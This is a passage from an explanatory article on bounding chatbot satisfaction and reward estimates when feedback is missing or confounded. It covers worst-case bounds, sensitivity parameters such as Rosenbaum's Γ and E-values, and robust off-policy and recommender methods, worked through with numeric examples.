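The earlier log of 1,000 answers contained 120 thumbs-up, 160 thumbs-down and 720 answers without a rating. Let q be the share of satisfied users among those who left no rating. If the ratings are honest, the share of all users who are satisfied is

s = 0.12 + 0.72q

We can get 0.12 and 0.72 from the log, but not q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Satisfaction is 12% if none of the silent users liked their answer and 84% if all of them did. The satisfaction rates in the two worlds that produce this log, 43% and 60%, are both in this range.

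The range is 72 percentage points wide, which equals the share of answers without a rating. Dominitz and Manski (2025) stress in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that a larger survey with the same response rate doesn't solve the problem.

These bounds also require the outcome to have a minimum and a maximum. If the company wanted to know how much money its answers save the average user, the silent users' savings could in principle be any amount, so the log alone would put no limit on the average.

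### Adding weaker assumptions

The missing-at-random assumption sets q equal to the raters' satisfaction rate of 43%, which reduces the range to a single value. Manski recommends starting with no assumption about the missing data and then adding only those that seem credible. For example, the company might assume that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. In terms of s, this means

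0.16/(1 − s) ≥ 0.12/s

The left side is the chance that a dissatisfied user leaves a rating, and the right side is the chance that a satisfied user does. Solving for s gives s ≥ 0.12/0.28, or about 43%. The upper limit is still 84%, which is the value of s if every dissatisfied user leaves a rating.

| Assumption about who rates | Possible satisfaction rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 84% |
| Dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate | 43% to 84% |
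| Satisfied users are at least as likely to rate | 12% to 43% |
| Both are equally likely to rate | 43% |

The company can't test any of these assumptions with its log. But it can be confident that annoyed users rate more often without knowing how much more often, and this is enough to rule out any value below 43%. For election polls, Dominitz and Manski mention another kind of intermediate assumption, which limits how far nonrespondents' preferences can differ from respondents'.

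An analyst can also combine the bounds from different groups of users. Suppose another version of the app, with a different rating button, collects 450 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down on 1,000 answers of the same type. The satisfaction rate among its users is then between 45% and 95%. If the users of both versions are equally satisfied, their common rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 45% and 84%. This assumption is partly testable. If the second version had collected 860 thumbs-up, the assumption would have been false, because the second range would have started at 86%, above the first version's maximum of 84%.

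### Sharp bounds and sampling error

Bounds are sharp if every value between them is compatible with the data and the assumptions. The range from 12% to 84% is sharp if the analyst assumes nothing about who rates. Any satisfaction rate s in the range is compatible with the log, because it only requires the share of silent users who are satisfied, q, to be (s − 0.12)/0.72. A rate of 48%, for instance, requires half of the silent users to be satisfied. If the analyst assumes that both versions of the app satisfy users equally, the range is still correct but no longer sharp, because the data and this assumption together rule out every rate below 45%.

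The endpoints are estimates from a sample. With 1,000 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points at each end, so the analyst might report a range of 10% to 86%. With a million answers, the margins would be less than a tenth of a point, but the range would still run from about 12% to 84%.

### What copies show

Copies give weaker bounds than thumbs ratings because copying has no equivalent of a thumbs-down. If users copy only answers they like, a copy rate of 0.3 means the probability that they like an answer could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

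If users copy an answer 20% of the time, the share who like it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. This range overlaps with the range for an answer copied 30% of the time, so the more-copied answer might be the worse one. Perhaps only 30% of users like it and all of them copy it, while everybody likes the other answer but only 20% copy it. Because both ranges extend to 1, a difference in copy rates can't show which answer is better unless users copy one of them every time.

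Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings together can show which of two types of answer more users like. If 60% of all users give the first type a thumbs-up and 50% give the second a thumbs-down, then at least 60% like the first and at most 50% like the second. This conclusion requires honest ratings but no assumption about why some users rate and others don't.

For copies, the analyst could instead assume a range for how often satisfied users act. Suppose that, for both answers, between 40% and 60% of the users who like the answer copy it. Dividing the copy rates by these limits puts the share of users who like the first answer between 50% and 75%, and the share who like the second between 33% and 50%. The analyst can then conclude that the first answer is at least as good as the second without assuming an exact copying rate.

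Even the lower bound depends on the assumption that only users who like an answer copy it. If up to 10% of the users who dislike an answer also copy it, a copy rate of 0.3 guarantees only that at least (0.3 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 22%, of users like it. If users who dislike an answer may copy it at any rate, the copy rate gives no information about how many like it.

### Comparing two systems

Developers often want to use a log from an older system to find out whether a new system would do better than another, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. If the new system would do things the older one never did, overlap fails, and developers can't identify the new system's average result from the log.

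The difference between two systems' results can still be easier to bound than either result alone. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) studies AI agents that choose software tools. Suppose a company scores each result from 0 to 1 and compares two rules for choosing tools. In 30% of cases, rule A picks a tool with no logged results for such cases. Rule B picks the same tool in two-thirds of these cases and a tool with logged results in all other cases. Rule A's average score is then uncertain by 0.3 and rule B's by 0.2, but the difference between them is uncertain by only 0.1, because the unknown results cancel where both rules pick the same tool.

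Li proves that the sharp width for the difference is

Width = (highest score − lowest score) × average of Σ |P(A picks the tool) − P(B picks the tool)|

where the sum covers the tools with no logged results and the average is over cases. If A and B never disagree about such tools, the log identifies the difference even though it identifies neither average score.

Li tested this on public questions that ask a system to pick the right software function or none. A correct choice scored 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0. Some functions were missing from the simulated logs. The bounds on the difference between a learned rule and a simple text-matching rule had an average width of 0.13. Making the learned rule decline whenever it would have picked an unlogged function increased the width to 0.21, because the text-matching rule still used those functions and the unknown results no longer cancelled.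 Making it copy the text-matching rule wherever they disagreed without enough data reduced the width to zero. But after a cautious allowance for sampling error, the lower bound on the improvement was never above zero in any of 15 runs on the public data, so the data never guaranteed that switching to the learned rule would help.

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) uses an ordinary estimate for cases with enough overlap and assumes the best or worst possible result for the others. Suppose a new answer style raises satisfaction by 10 points on topics that make up 90% of use, and the log has no information about its effect on the rest. That unknown effect could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so the overall effect lies between 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 and 0.9 × 10 + 10 = 19 points. If the log covered 95% of use, the range would be 4.5 to 14.5 points, and the company would know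 that the new style helps overall. This method still assumes no unmeasured confounders. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives bounds for cases where that assumption fails to a limited degree.

A company could also avoid the problem by evaluating a different system that takes only actions that appear in the log. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, notes that this can be desirable but no longer evaluates the original system. Manski is more critical of similar choices in economics, where he thinks researchers often replace the question that matters with one they can answer precisely.

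### Reward functions that fit the same data

A reward model has to score every possible answer, so the unknown is a whole function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce that data. The ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining functions lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, Bradley-Terry rewards include an unknown constant, which doesn't affect the choice of the best answer but does affect estimates of satisfaction.

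Longer interactions add an ambiguity about timing. Suppose a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. A conversation with rewards of 1 and then 3 has a total of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and so does one with rewards of 2.8 and then 1. If people compare only whole conversations with the same starting point, the data can't show how the total is divided between the replies. This doesn't matter for finding the best behaviour, because moving reward between replies in this way leaves the totals unchanged. If people also compared fragments of conversations, including single steps, the rewards would be fully determined under the Bradley-Terry model.

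Choices without errors can be less informative than noisy ones. For example, answers A, B and C might have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, or of 3, 1 and 0. Someone who never makes a mistake chooses A over B and B over C in both cases. But the difference matters if a chatbot must choose between giving B and taking a gamble that is equally likely to turn out as good as A or as bad as C. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so B is better with the first set of rewards and worse with the second. If people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, they would distinguish the two cases, because people would choose A over B 73% of the time in the first and 88% in the second. Skalse and colleagues caution that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, which is an assumption about users.

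Ambiguity that is harmless in one setting can become serious in another. Suppose a developer learns rewards by watching which actions an expert takes, and the expert cares about each action's average result. A clarifying question gets a useful reply half of the time. Its average value is 2 whether a useful reply is worth 4 and a useless one 0, or a useful reply is worth −6 and a useless one 10. The expert would act the same way in both cases. But if the chatbot's users give useful replies 90% of the time, the question is worth 3.6 with the first pair of rewards and −4.4 with the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with this kind of data, an action's average reward can be almost anything in a new environment where the action's results have different probabilities.

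### Planning for the worst compatible reward

By this standard, data are either sufficient for a task or not. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes measuring how much reward a choice could lose because of the ambiguity. Suppose two reward functions fit the data. One gives answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, while the other gives A 0.95 and B 1. The best answer depends on which function is right, so the data are insufficient by the earlier standard, but choosing A loses at most 0.05 in either case.

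In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions, and those that remain form the feasible set. Most existing methods pick one function from the set arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead pick the option whose largest loss across all functions in the set is smallest. If the true reward function is in the set, the actual loss can't exceed that amount.

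Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly a person prefers one way of behaving to another, measured by the difference in expected total reward. It works in three steps:

1. It estimates from recorded behaviour how often each alternative takes each action in each situation.
2. It searches the feasible set for the reward functions that give the largest difference, M, and the smallest, m. The search adjusts the rewards step by step and penalises any conflict with the feedback.
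3. It reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as its estimate and half the width, (M − m)/2, as the largest possible error.

The midpoint is the value with the smallest worst-case error. For the thumbs log, the midpoint is 48% satisfaction, which is off by at most 36 points, whereas the missing-at-random estimate of 43% could be off by as much as 41.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data and computation, the algorithm's error will very probably be at most (M − m)/2 plus a small amount ε. The data needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as much. Shrinking (M − m)/2 requires new feedback from the person, because more recordings of the same behaviour don't change it. The proof assumes that at least one reward function satisfies all the feedback by some margin.

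They illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, who values three objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm isn't given these values. It gets one demonstration and five comparisons, and estimates how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The feedback is consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. An arbitrary function from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Still, the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't show which option Alice prefers.

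The experiment gives the algorithm exact information about the environment and the behaviour, so it doesn't test how well the method works with limited data. Alice's comparisons also contain no mistakes. With a real person, a single wrong comparison could exclude the true reward function from the feasible set, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Making decisions with ranges

If the worst possible result of one option is better than the best possible result of another, a company can rule out the second. When the ranges overlap, the company needs a decision rule, and Manski discusses two that don't require probabilities for the unknown values. With the worst-case rule, or maximin, the company picks the option whose worst possible result is highest. With minimax regret, it finds the most each option could lose compared with the best alternative, then picks the option for which that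 loss is smallest.

Suppose a chatbot's current answer style has 350 thumbs-up, 550 thumbs-down and 100 unrated answers, while a new style has the 120 thumbs-up, 160 thumbs-down and 720 unrated answers from the earlier log.

| | Current style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Possible satisfaction rate | 35% to 45% | 12% to 84% |
| Lowest possible satisfaction | 35% | 12% |
| Largest possible regret | 84 − 35 = 49 points | 45 − 12 = 33 points |

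Under the worst-case rule, the company keeps the current style because satisfaction with it can't fall below 35%. Under minimax regret, the company chooses the new style because it could gain more by switching than it could lose. When the true values of two options can lie anywhere in their ranges, minimax regret always favors the option with the higher midpoint.

If the company can give different styles to different users, the minimax-regret choice is a mixture. Under Manski's formula, 49/(49 + 33), or about 60%, of users get the new style. The largest possible regret is then about 20 points, whichever style is better. Under the worst-case rule, everyone still gets the current style.

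A credible assumption can make the two rules agree. If, for both styles, dissatisfied users are at least as likely as satisfied ones to rate, the ranges become 39% to 45% for the current style and 43% to 84% for the new one. The new style is then the choice under both rules, and choosing it could lose at most about 2 points.

But neither rule corrects the bias in copies. The more-copied answer has the higher minimum and the higher midpoint, so both rules rank answers by their raw copy rates. In the earlier example, users prefer the conversational answers but copy only 8% of them and 30% of the factual ones. Under either rule, the company would choose the factual answers, even though the bounds show that this could lower satisfaction by up to 70 points.

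A company could instead assign probabilities to the values in each range and maximise expected satisfaction. If it considered all values within a range equally likely, it would compare the midpoints and choose the new style. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers usually have little basis for choosing such probabilities when data are missing.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

In 1954 William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the largest error that missing responses could cause in a survey. According to Manski, Cochran later played down the idea because the calculated maximums were too large to be useful.

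Manski replies that researchers should accept the limits of what they know. He argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, a principle he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The width of the bounds also shows how much of an estimate's precision comes from its assumptions. If 95% of users rated their answers, the range would be 5 points wide, so a wrong missing-at-random assumption could bias the estimate by at most 5 points. In the thumbs log, the assumption removes 72 points of uncertainty. About 0.1% of messages at Meta get a Love reaction, so based on the reactions alone, the share of messages that pleased their readers could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 100%.

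A better argument against worst-case bounds is that they can leave out relevant experience. Dominitz and Manski note that recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2%, so the worst-case range for a candidate's support would be at least 98 points wide, yet polls often come within a few points of the result. Pollsters can use past elections to judge how far their respondents differ from other voters, which gives them some basis for a much narrower range. A chatbot company can't rely on that record, because the people who answer polls and the people who press thumbs-up may differ from everyone else in different ways.

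## How badly must an assumption fail to change the conclusion?

An analyst can also suppose that an assumption fails by a specified amount and check whether the conclusion still holds. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis, and it is a middle option between trusting the assumption and dropping it. The specified amount is called the sensitivity parameter.

### One parameter for the thumbs log

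In the log with 120 thumbs-up, 160 thumbs-down and 720 unrated answers, let g be the probability that a dissatisfied user leaves a rating, divided by the same probability for a satisfied user. The missing-at-random assumption sets g to 1. If s is the share of satisfied users, then

g = [0.16/(1 − s)] / [0.12/s] = (4/3) × s/(1 − s)

Rearranging gives the odds of satisfaction:

s/(1 − s) = 0.75g

The 0.75 is the number of thumbs-up divided by the number of thumbs-down. Each value of g therefore implies one satisfaction rate:

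| g | Satisfied users | Chance that a satisfied user rates | Chance that a dissatisfied user rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/11 | 12% | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1/2 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4/3 | 50% | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 84% | 0.14 | 1 |

The first and last rows are the worst-case limits.

Most users are satisfied if g is above 4/3, and most are dissatisfied if it is below. Because the majority changes once dissatisfied users are a third more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the company shouldn't rely on this log for either conclusion. It is safer to conclude that at least a quarter of users are satisfied, which holds unless satisfied users are more than 2.25 times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones.

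Sampling error raises the threshold. With only 280 ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.75 runs from about 0.59 to 0.95, so the company can be confident that most users are satisfied only if g is above about 1.7. More data would lower this threshold towards 4/3, but not below it.

The calculation can also include other failures. Suppose 10% of the dissatisfied users who rate press thumbs-up by mistake. Then only about 102 of the 280 raters are satisfied, the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied raters falls from 0.75 to 0.575, and the threshold for g rises to 1.74.

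### Comparing chatbots and answers

Comparisons between chatbots can be less sensitive to g than satisfaction rates are. Suppose a second chatbot gets 150 thumbs-up and 130 thumbs-down on 1,000 answers. Its odds of satisfaction are 1.15g, compared with 0.75g for the first. If g is the same for both chatbots, the second is better whatever its value. With g = 1 the satisfaction rates are 43% and 54%, and with g = 2 they are 60% and 70%.

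The order changes only if g for the first chatbot is more than 1.54 times g for the second. This could happen if the second chatbot apologises so politely that annoyed users don't bother to complain. With g = 2 for the first and g = 1 for the second, the first is better, by 60% to 54%.

A similar calculation works for choices between two answers. Let k be the probability that someone who prefers answer A appears in the data, divided by the same probability for someone who prefers B. The odds of a vote for A are then k times the odds in the whole population. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds, so

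True reward difference = observed reward difference − ln k

If k could be anything from 1/1.5 to 1.5, an answer that wins more than 60% of the votes is the better one, but a closer result doesn't settle which is better. In the earlier example of medical experts, the technical answer won 74% of the votes. Reversing that result takes a k above 2.85, and k was 8.1 because experts asked the question much more often. In the Chatbot Arena votes, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 model 64.7% of the time, and reversing that result would take a k above 1.83.

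A reward model learns from many pairs. If k differs between them, the model will learn the differences in ln k as if they were differences in preference.

Published analyses of this kind for reward models are hard to find. One arXiv search for work since 2025 on sensitivity parameters and preference data found none, although a single search could easily miss some. The closest match was Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers control the strength of the confounding and vary it, but they give no way to bound it in data where it is unknown. The standard methods for this kind of analysis come from medicine and the social sciences.

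### Rosenbaum's bound

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed in 1987 to compare two people with the same recorded features and limit how much their propensities can differ. If the propensities are e₁ and e₂, then

1/Γ ≤ [e₁/(1 − e₁)] / [e₂/(1 − e₂)] ≤ Γ

When Γ = 1, people with the same recorded features have the same propensity, so there is no hidden confounding. Γ differs from g because it limits a ratio of odds. If satisfied users rate with probability 0.2 and dissatisfied users with probability 0.4, g is 2 but Γ must be at least 2.67.

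Rosenbaum designed his method for matched pairs. Suppose a company pairs up users with the same recorded features, one of whom got a long answer and the other a short one. In 100 of the pairs, exactly one user was satisfied, and in 65 of those it was the user with the long answer. If length made no difference to anyone and there were no hidden confounding, this would be like getting 65 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. For a given Γ, hidden confounding can raise the probability of heads to at most Γ/(1 + Γ).

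| Γ | Highest probability of "heads" | Chance of 65 or more out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 18% |

The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.3. A hidden factor that changes the odds of getting a long answer by 30% could therefore explain the result.

### Choosing the worst weights

Inverse propensity scoring doesn't use pairs, so it needs a different version of the limit. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares each person's true propensity e with the average propensity p of people with the same recorded features:

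1/Λ ≤ [e/(1 − e)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Λ

The analyst can estimate p from the log but not e. Because 1/e − 1 is one over the odds of e, the limit on the odds is also a limit on the weight, 1/e:

1 + (1/p − 1)/Λ ≤ 1/e ≤ 1 + (1/p − 1)Λ

In the thumbs log, p is 0.28 and the ordinary weight is 3.6. With Λ = 2, the true weight of each rating could be anything from 2.3 to 6.1.

Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, turn these limits into a range of estimates, using the version of IPS that divides by the sum of the weights. The highest estimate comes from giving every thumbs-up the largest allowed weight and every thumbs-down the smallest, and the lowest comes from doing the reverse. For ratings on a longer scale, they prove that the highest estimate comes from giving the largest adjustment to all ratings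 above some cut-off and the smallest to the rest, so a computer only has to try each cut-off to find it.

The true weights must also satisfy another condition. The 280 ratings stand in for all 1,000 answers, so their weights should add up to about 1,000. Imposing this narrows the range:

| Λ | Satisfaction rate with the worst weights | If the weights must also add up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
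| 1.5 | 30% to 57% | 33% to 57% |
| 2 | 22% to 67% | 27% to 63% |
| 3 | 14% to 78% | 22% to 70% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 12% to 84% |

Without a limit on Λ, the last column gives the worst-case bounds again. Methods that use more such conditions can give tighter ranges, as *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) found when evaluating policies. But when the researchers trained a policy to maximise its estimated lower bound, the bound calculated from the training data was above the policy's true value. Optimising a policy against an estimated bound can therefore make the bound too optimistic, just as training a model makes its loss on the training data too optimistic.

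To account for sampling error, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly resample the data, calculate the lowest and highest estimates each time, and form a confidence interval from the extremes. In simulations with samples of 200, they aimed for intervals that fail 10% of the time. The failure rate was close to this when propensities were moderate, but it reached 34% in one case with a high Λ and some propensities near zero, so the method still needs overlap even though it allows for hidden confounding.

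They also applied the method to a survey of 1,107 Americans. People who ate more than 12 servings of fish a month had much more mercury in their blood than people who ate one or none, after adjusting for features such as age, income and smoking. The difference remained significant at Λ = 2.72 but not at Λ = 7.39. With Rosenbaum's method, it was still significant at Γ = 7.39. The two results are closer than they look, because a violation of size Λ in Tan's model can be as large as Λ² in Rosenbaum's, and 2.72² is about 7.39.

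### E-values

Both models limit how strongly a hidden factor affects who gets a treatment or leaves a rating, but not how strongly it affects the outcome. The E-value from *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) accounts for both relationships. It is the smallest strength that both would need for a hidden factor to completely explain away an observed effect.

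Suppose 60% of users with long answers are satisfied, compared with 50% of users with short ones, for a ratio of 1.2. A hidden trait might be up to R₁ times as common among the users with long answers, and might make satisfaction up to R₂ times as likely. The trait alone can then create a ratio of at most

R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) derives this limit without assuming anything else about the hidden factor, such as that it is a single yes-or-no trait. Setting R₁ and R₂ to the same value E, and the limit to the observed ratio RR, gives

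E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For ratios below 1, the analyst first replaces RR with 1/RR. In the example, E is 1.2 + √0.24, or about 1.69.

A trait of this strength might explain the effect. Suppose that all users with long answers have the trait, along with 59% of the others, and that 60% of people with the trait are satisfied, compared with 35.5% of those without it. The satisfaction rates are then 60% and 50%, a ratio of 1.2, even if length makes no difference. But if only half of the users with long answers and 30% of the others had the trait, the same effect on satisfaction would produce a ratio of only about 1.1.

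One link can also be weaker than the E-value if the other is stronger. A trait 1.3 times as common among users who got long answers could explain the whole effect if it made satisfaction 3.6 times as likely. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* shows that confounding can't always reach the limit behind the E-value, so in some cases even a trait with links this strong couldn't explain the whole effect.

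The E-value is for comparisons such as long answers against short ones. It doesn't replace g in the thumbs log, where satisfaction may affect who leaves a rating.

### Choosing policies under hidden confounding

The same worst-case weights can help a developer decide when to change a system. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, compare each new policy with the current one, using whichever allowed weights make the new policy look worst, and choose the policy that scores best. Keeping the current policy scores zero, so the method recommends a change only if the estimated improvement is positive under all allowed weights. They prove that the chosen policy will be no worse than the current one, apart from sampling error, if the true weights are within the allowed range.

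Kallus and Zhou tested this on a famous failure of observational research. An observational study had suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the treatment arm of a parallel randomised trial early because heart disease had increased. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on data from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome combined real blood pressure readings with a hypothetical treatment benefit that they varied.

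| Assumed benefit of treatment | Policies that ignore hidden confounding | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Do harm | Treats almost nobody, avoiding harm |
| Moderate | Do harm | Improves on treating nobody, for some values of Γ |
| Large | Do well | Treats too few people and does worse |

The last row shows what is lost by being cautious. A chatbot company that switched to a new answer style only when it was certain the style was better would likewise miss some real improvements.

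Hidden confounding is harder to allow for when it affects a series of decisions, as in a long conversation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes medical examples in which conclusions held up to a Γ above 5 when confounding affected one decision, but became uninformative at about 1.5 when it affected every decision. The weights for successive decisions multiply, so five weights that are each wrong by a factor of 1.5 can make the product wrong by a factor of 7.6. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead reweights the situations in which a system spends its time, assuming that the hidden factor at each step does not depend on its earlier values.

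### Training recommender systems

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis*, train the model for the worst case to protect against unmeasured confounders such as users' finances. Their method, Robust Deconfounder, calculates the allowed range for each weight. It then alternates between adjusting the weights within those ranges to increase the model's weighted error and adjusting the model to reduce that error.

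In the basic IPS version, the error is highest when every weight is at its upper limit, because prediction errors can't be negative and the weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. If the first step fully succeeds, the method is just IPS with different weights. Kallus and Zhou avoid this by dividing by the sum of the weights, so raising them all by the same proportion has no effect.

Ding and colleagues' second version compares the new model's errors with an existing model's. In the worst case, items on which the new model does worse get high weights and items on which it does better get low weights. They prove that if the new model still does better under these weights, it is more accurate, given enough data and true propensities within the limits.

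They tested both versions on ratings of randomly chosen songs and coats, and on randomly assigned short videos. The table gives the nDCG for the top 5 songs, top 5 coats and top 50 videos. AutoDebias learns its weights from a small random sample.

| Method | Songs (Yahoo! R3) | Coats | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.553 | 0.486 | 0.113 |
| IPS, robust | 0.581 | 0.515 | 0.127 |
| IPS, robust with comparison | 0.583 | 0.503 | 0.130 |
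| Doubly robust | 0.562 | 0.495 | 0.114 |
| Doubly robust, robust | 0.580 | 0.509 | 0.128 |
| Doubly robust, robust with comparison | 0.584 | 0.508 | 0.143 |
| AutoDebias | 0.642 | 0.526 | 0.137 |
| AutoDebias, robust | 0.645 | 0.534 | 0.218 |
| AutoDebias, robust with comparison | 0.658 | 0.565 | 0.149 |

Both versions improved every method on every dataset. The choice of method still mattered more for songs, where ordinary AutoDebias beat all the robust versions of the other two methods. The researchers then hid some of the positive song ratings from the training data to create confounding of a known kind. The robust versions again did better, usually by the widest margin when 80% of the positive ratings were hidden.

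These gains don't show that the limits contained the true propensities. Ding and colleagues chose the settings, including Γ, by checking accuracy on 5% of the random ratings. This test selects the Γ that most improves the recommendations, which may not match the actual strength of the hidden confounding. Ding and colleagues leave estimating Γ automatically to future work.

### What is a plausible value?

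An analyst can compare the hidden factor with recorded ones by removing a recorded feature, recalculating the propensities and measuring how much their odds change. In the first example of a chatbot log, 40% of coding answers, 10% of chat answers and 25% of all answers got a rating. Leaving out the topic would make the odds of a rating wrong by a factor of 2 for coding and 3 for chat. An analyst who thinks a hidden factor could matter as much as the topic should therefore consider values of Λ up to 3.

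For hormone therapy, Kallus and Zhou found that removing a single feature usually changed the odds by no more than about 20%, although age and a few others had larger effects. A policy trained with Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the actual confounding corresponded to a Γ of 1.1 to 1.2. One trained with Γ = 1.14 remained safe up to about 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker than assumed.

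This comparison assumes that hidden factors resemble recorded ones. But satisfaction might affect who leaves a rating more than any feature in the log does, and companies may have recorded features because they were easy to measure, not because they were important.

A survey or a random sample can measure the parameter more directly. If 60 out of 100 randomly chosen users say they are satisfied, g in the thumbs log is about 2, with a 95% range of roughly 1.4 to 3.1. The survey already measures satisfaction for that month, so the estimate of g is mainly useful for later logs. Applying it to them assumes that g hasn't changed much, which may be wrong if the company has since moved the rating button.

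Without such data, analysts use judgment. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes the advice to rely on subject experts, since the data contain no evidence about the hidden factor. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* leaves the choice to policymakers, based on their prior beliefs.

### Does this only move the untestable judgment?

A critic could object that the range for g is as untestable as the assumption that g is 1. Every value from 2/11 to 7 fits the thumbs log equally well, and a company could pick a range that gives the result it wants. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) similarly object in *Removing Hidden Confounding in Recommendation* that the worst-case approach in recommendation is valid only if the true propensities are close enough to the estimated ones. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders*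 (2023) also counts Ding and colleagues' limit as an additional assumption.

E-values are easy to misuse because a value of 1.69 is neither reassuring nor worrying until someone judges how strong the hidden factors might be. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that misuse occurs. But they point out that 52 of 69 sampled papers without E-values, from the same journals, apparently didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

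The objection is right that someone still has to make a judgment about g. But ordinary IPS requires a stricter one, because it sets g to exactly 1, and a range that includes 1 is more likely to contain the true value. An analyst can also report the threshold without choosing a range. It follows from arithmetic that most users are satisfied only if g is above 4/3, and readers who disagree about g can each draw their own conclusion.

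This works best when the parameter has a plain meaning. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* recommends parameters that people can judge from their knowledge of the subject. A support team may well have an informed opinion on whether annoyed users are a third more likely to leave a rating, but probably not on the odds ratio Λ.

The first formal sensitivity analysis of an observational study shows that such judgments can be convincing. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, to explain the link, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had measured the predisposition, but so large a difference seemed unlikely, which strengthened the case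 that smoking causes cancer. In the thumbs log, a factor of 4/3 is enough to change the verdict, and a difference that small is hard to rule out.

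## Can better data collection replace the assumptions?

If a company can't determine by argument how much more often dissatisfied users leave ratings, it can survey some of the users who left none. Of the 720 silent users in the thumbs log, 309 are satisfied in world A, where everyone is equally likely to rate, and 480 are satisfied in world B, where dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate. If the company asks 72 of the 720, chosen at random, whether they liked the answer, it would expect about 31 satisfied users in world A and 48 in world B. The standard error is about 4 users, so these counts are roughly four standard errors apart, and the survey will almost always show which world is wrong.

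### Following up with silent users

The follow-up also gives an estimate that doesn't depend on either world. The company chose one silent user in ten, so it knows the propensity and can count each reply ten times. If 48 of the 72 are satisfied, the estimate is

120 + 48/0.1 = 600 satisfied users

Each of the 120 thumbs-up counts once because the company already has responses from everyone who pressed the button. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, whereas the log alone was consistent with any satisfaction rate from 12% to 84%.

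The company no longer needs to know why people stayed silent, but it needs the 72 to answer, and to answer sincerely. Suppose 18 of them ignore the question and 36 of the other 54 are satisfied. Then between 36 and 54 of the 72 liked the answer, so overall satisfaction is between 48% and 66%. Sampling error widens this range to roughly 40% to 73%, which makes world A possible again. Asking more people would reduce the sampling error but not the 18-point gap between 48% and 66%, so sending reminders to the 18 who didn't answer may help more than a larger sample.

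Polite but false replies are a smaller worry here. World A would produce 48 positive replies only if about 17 of its 41 dissatisfied users said they were satisfied. If one in ten dissatisfied users in world B did this, the estimate would rise from 60% to 62%.

### Swapping search results at random

Searchers can't easily report which results they looked at, so researchers randomise the ranking instead. In the swap experiment by Joachims and colleagues, chance decides whether the top page stays or moves to position k, so the pages that stay and the pages that move have the same average relevance R. If users examine position k with probability θₖ, the position-based model gives

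(click rate after moving to k) / (click rate in first place) = θₖR / θ₁R = θₖ/θ₁

The unknown relevance cancels in the ratio of click rates. If the pages get clicks 30% of the time in first place and 12% in fourth, users examine fourth place 40% as often as first.

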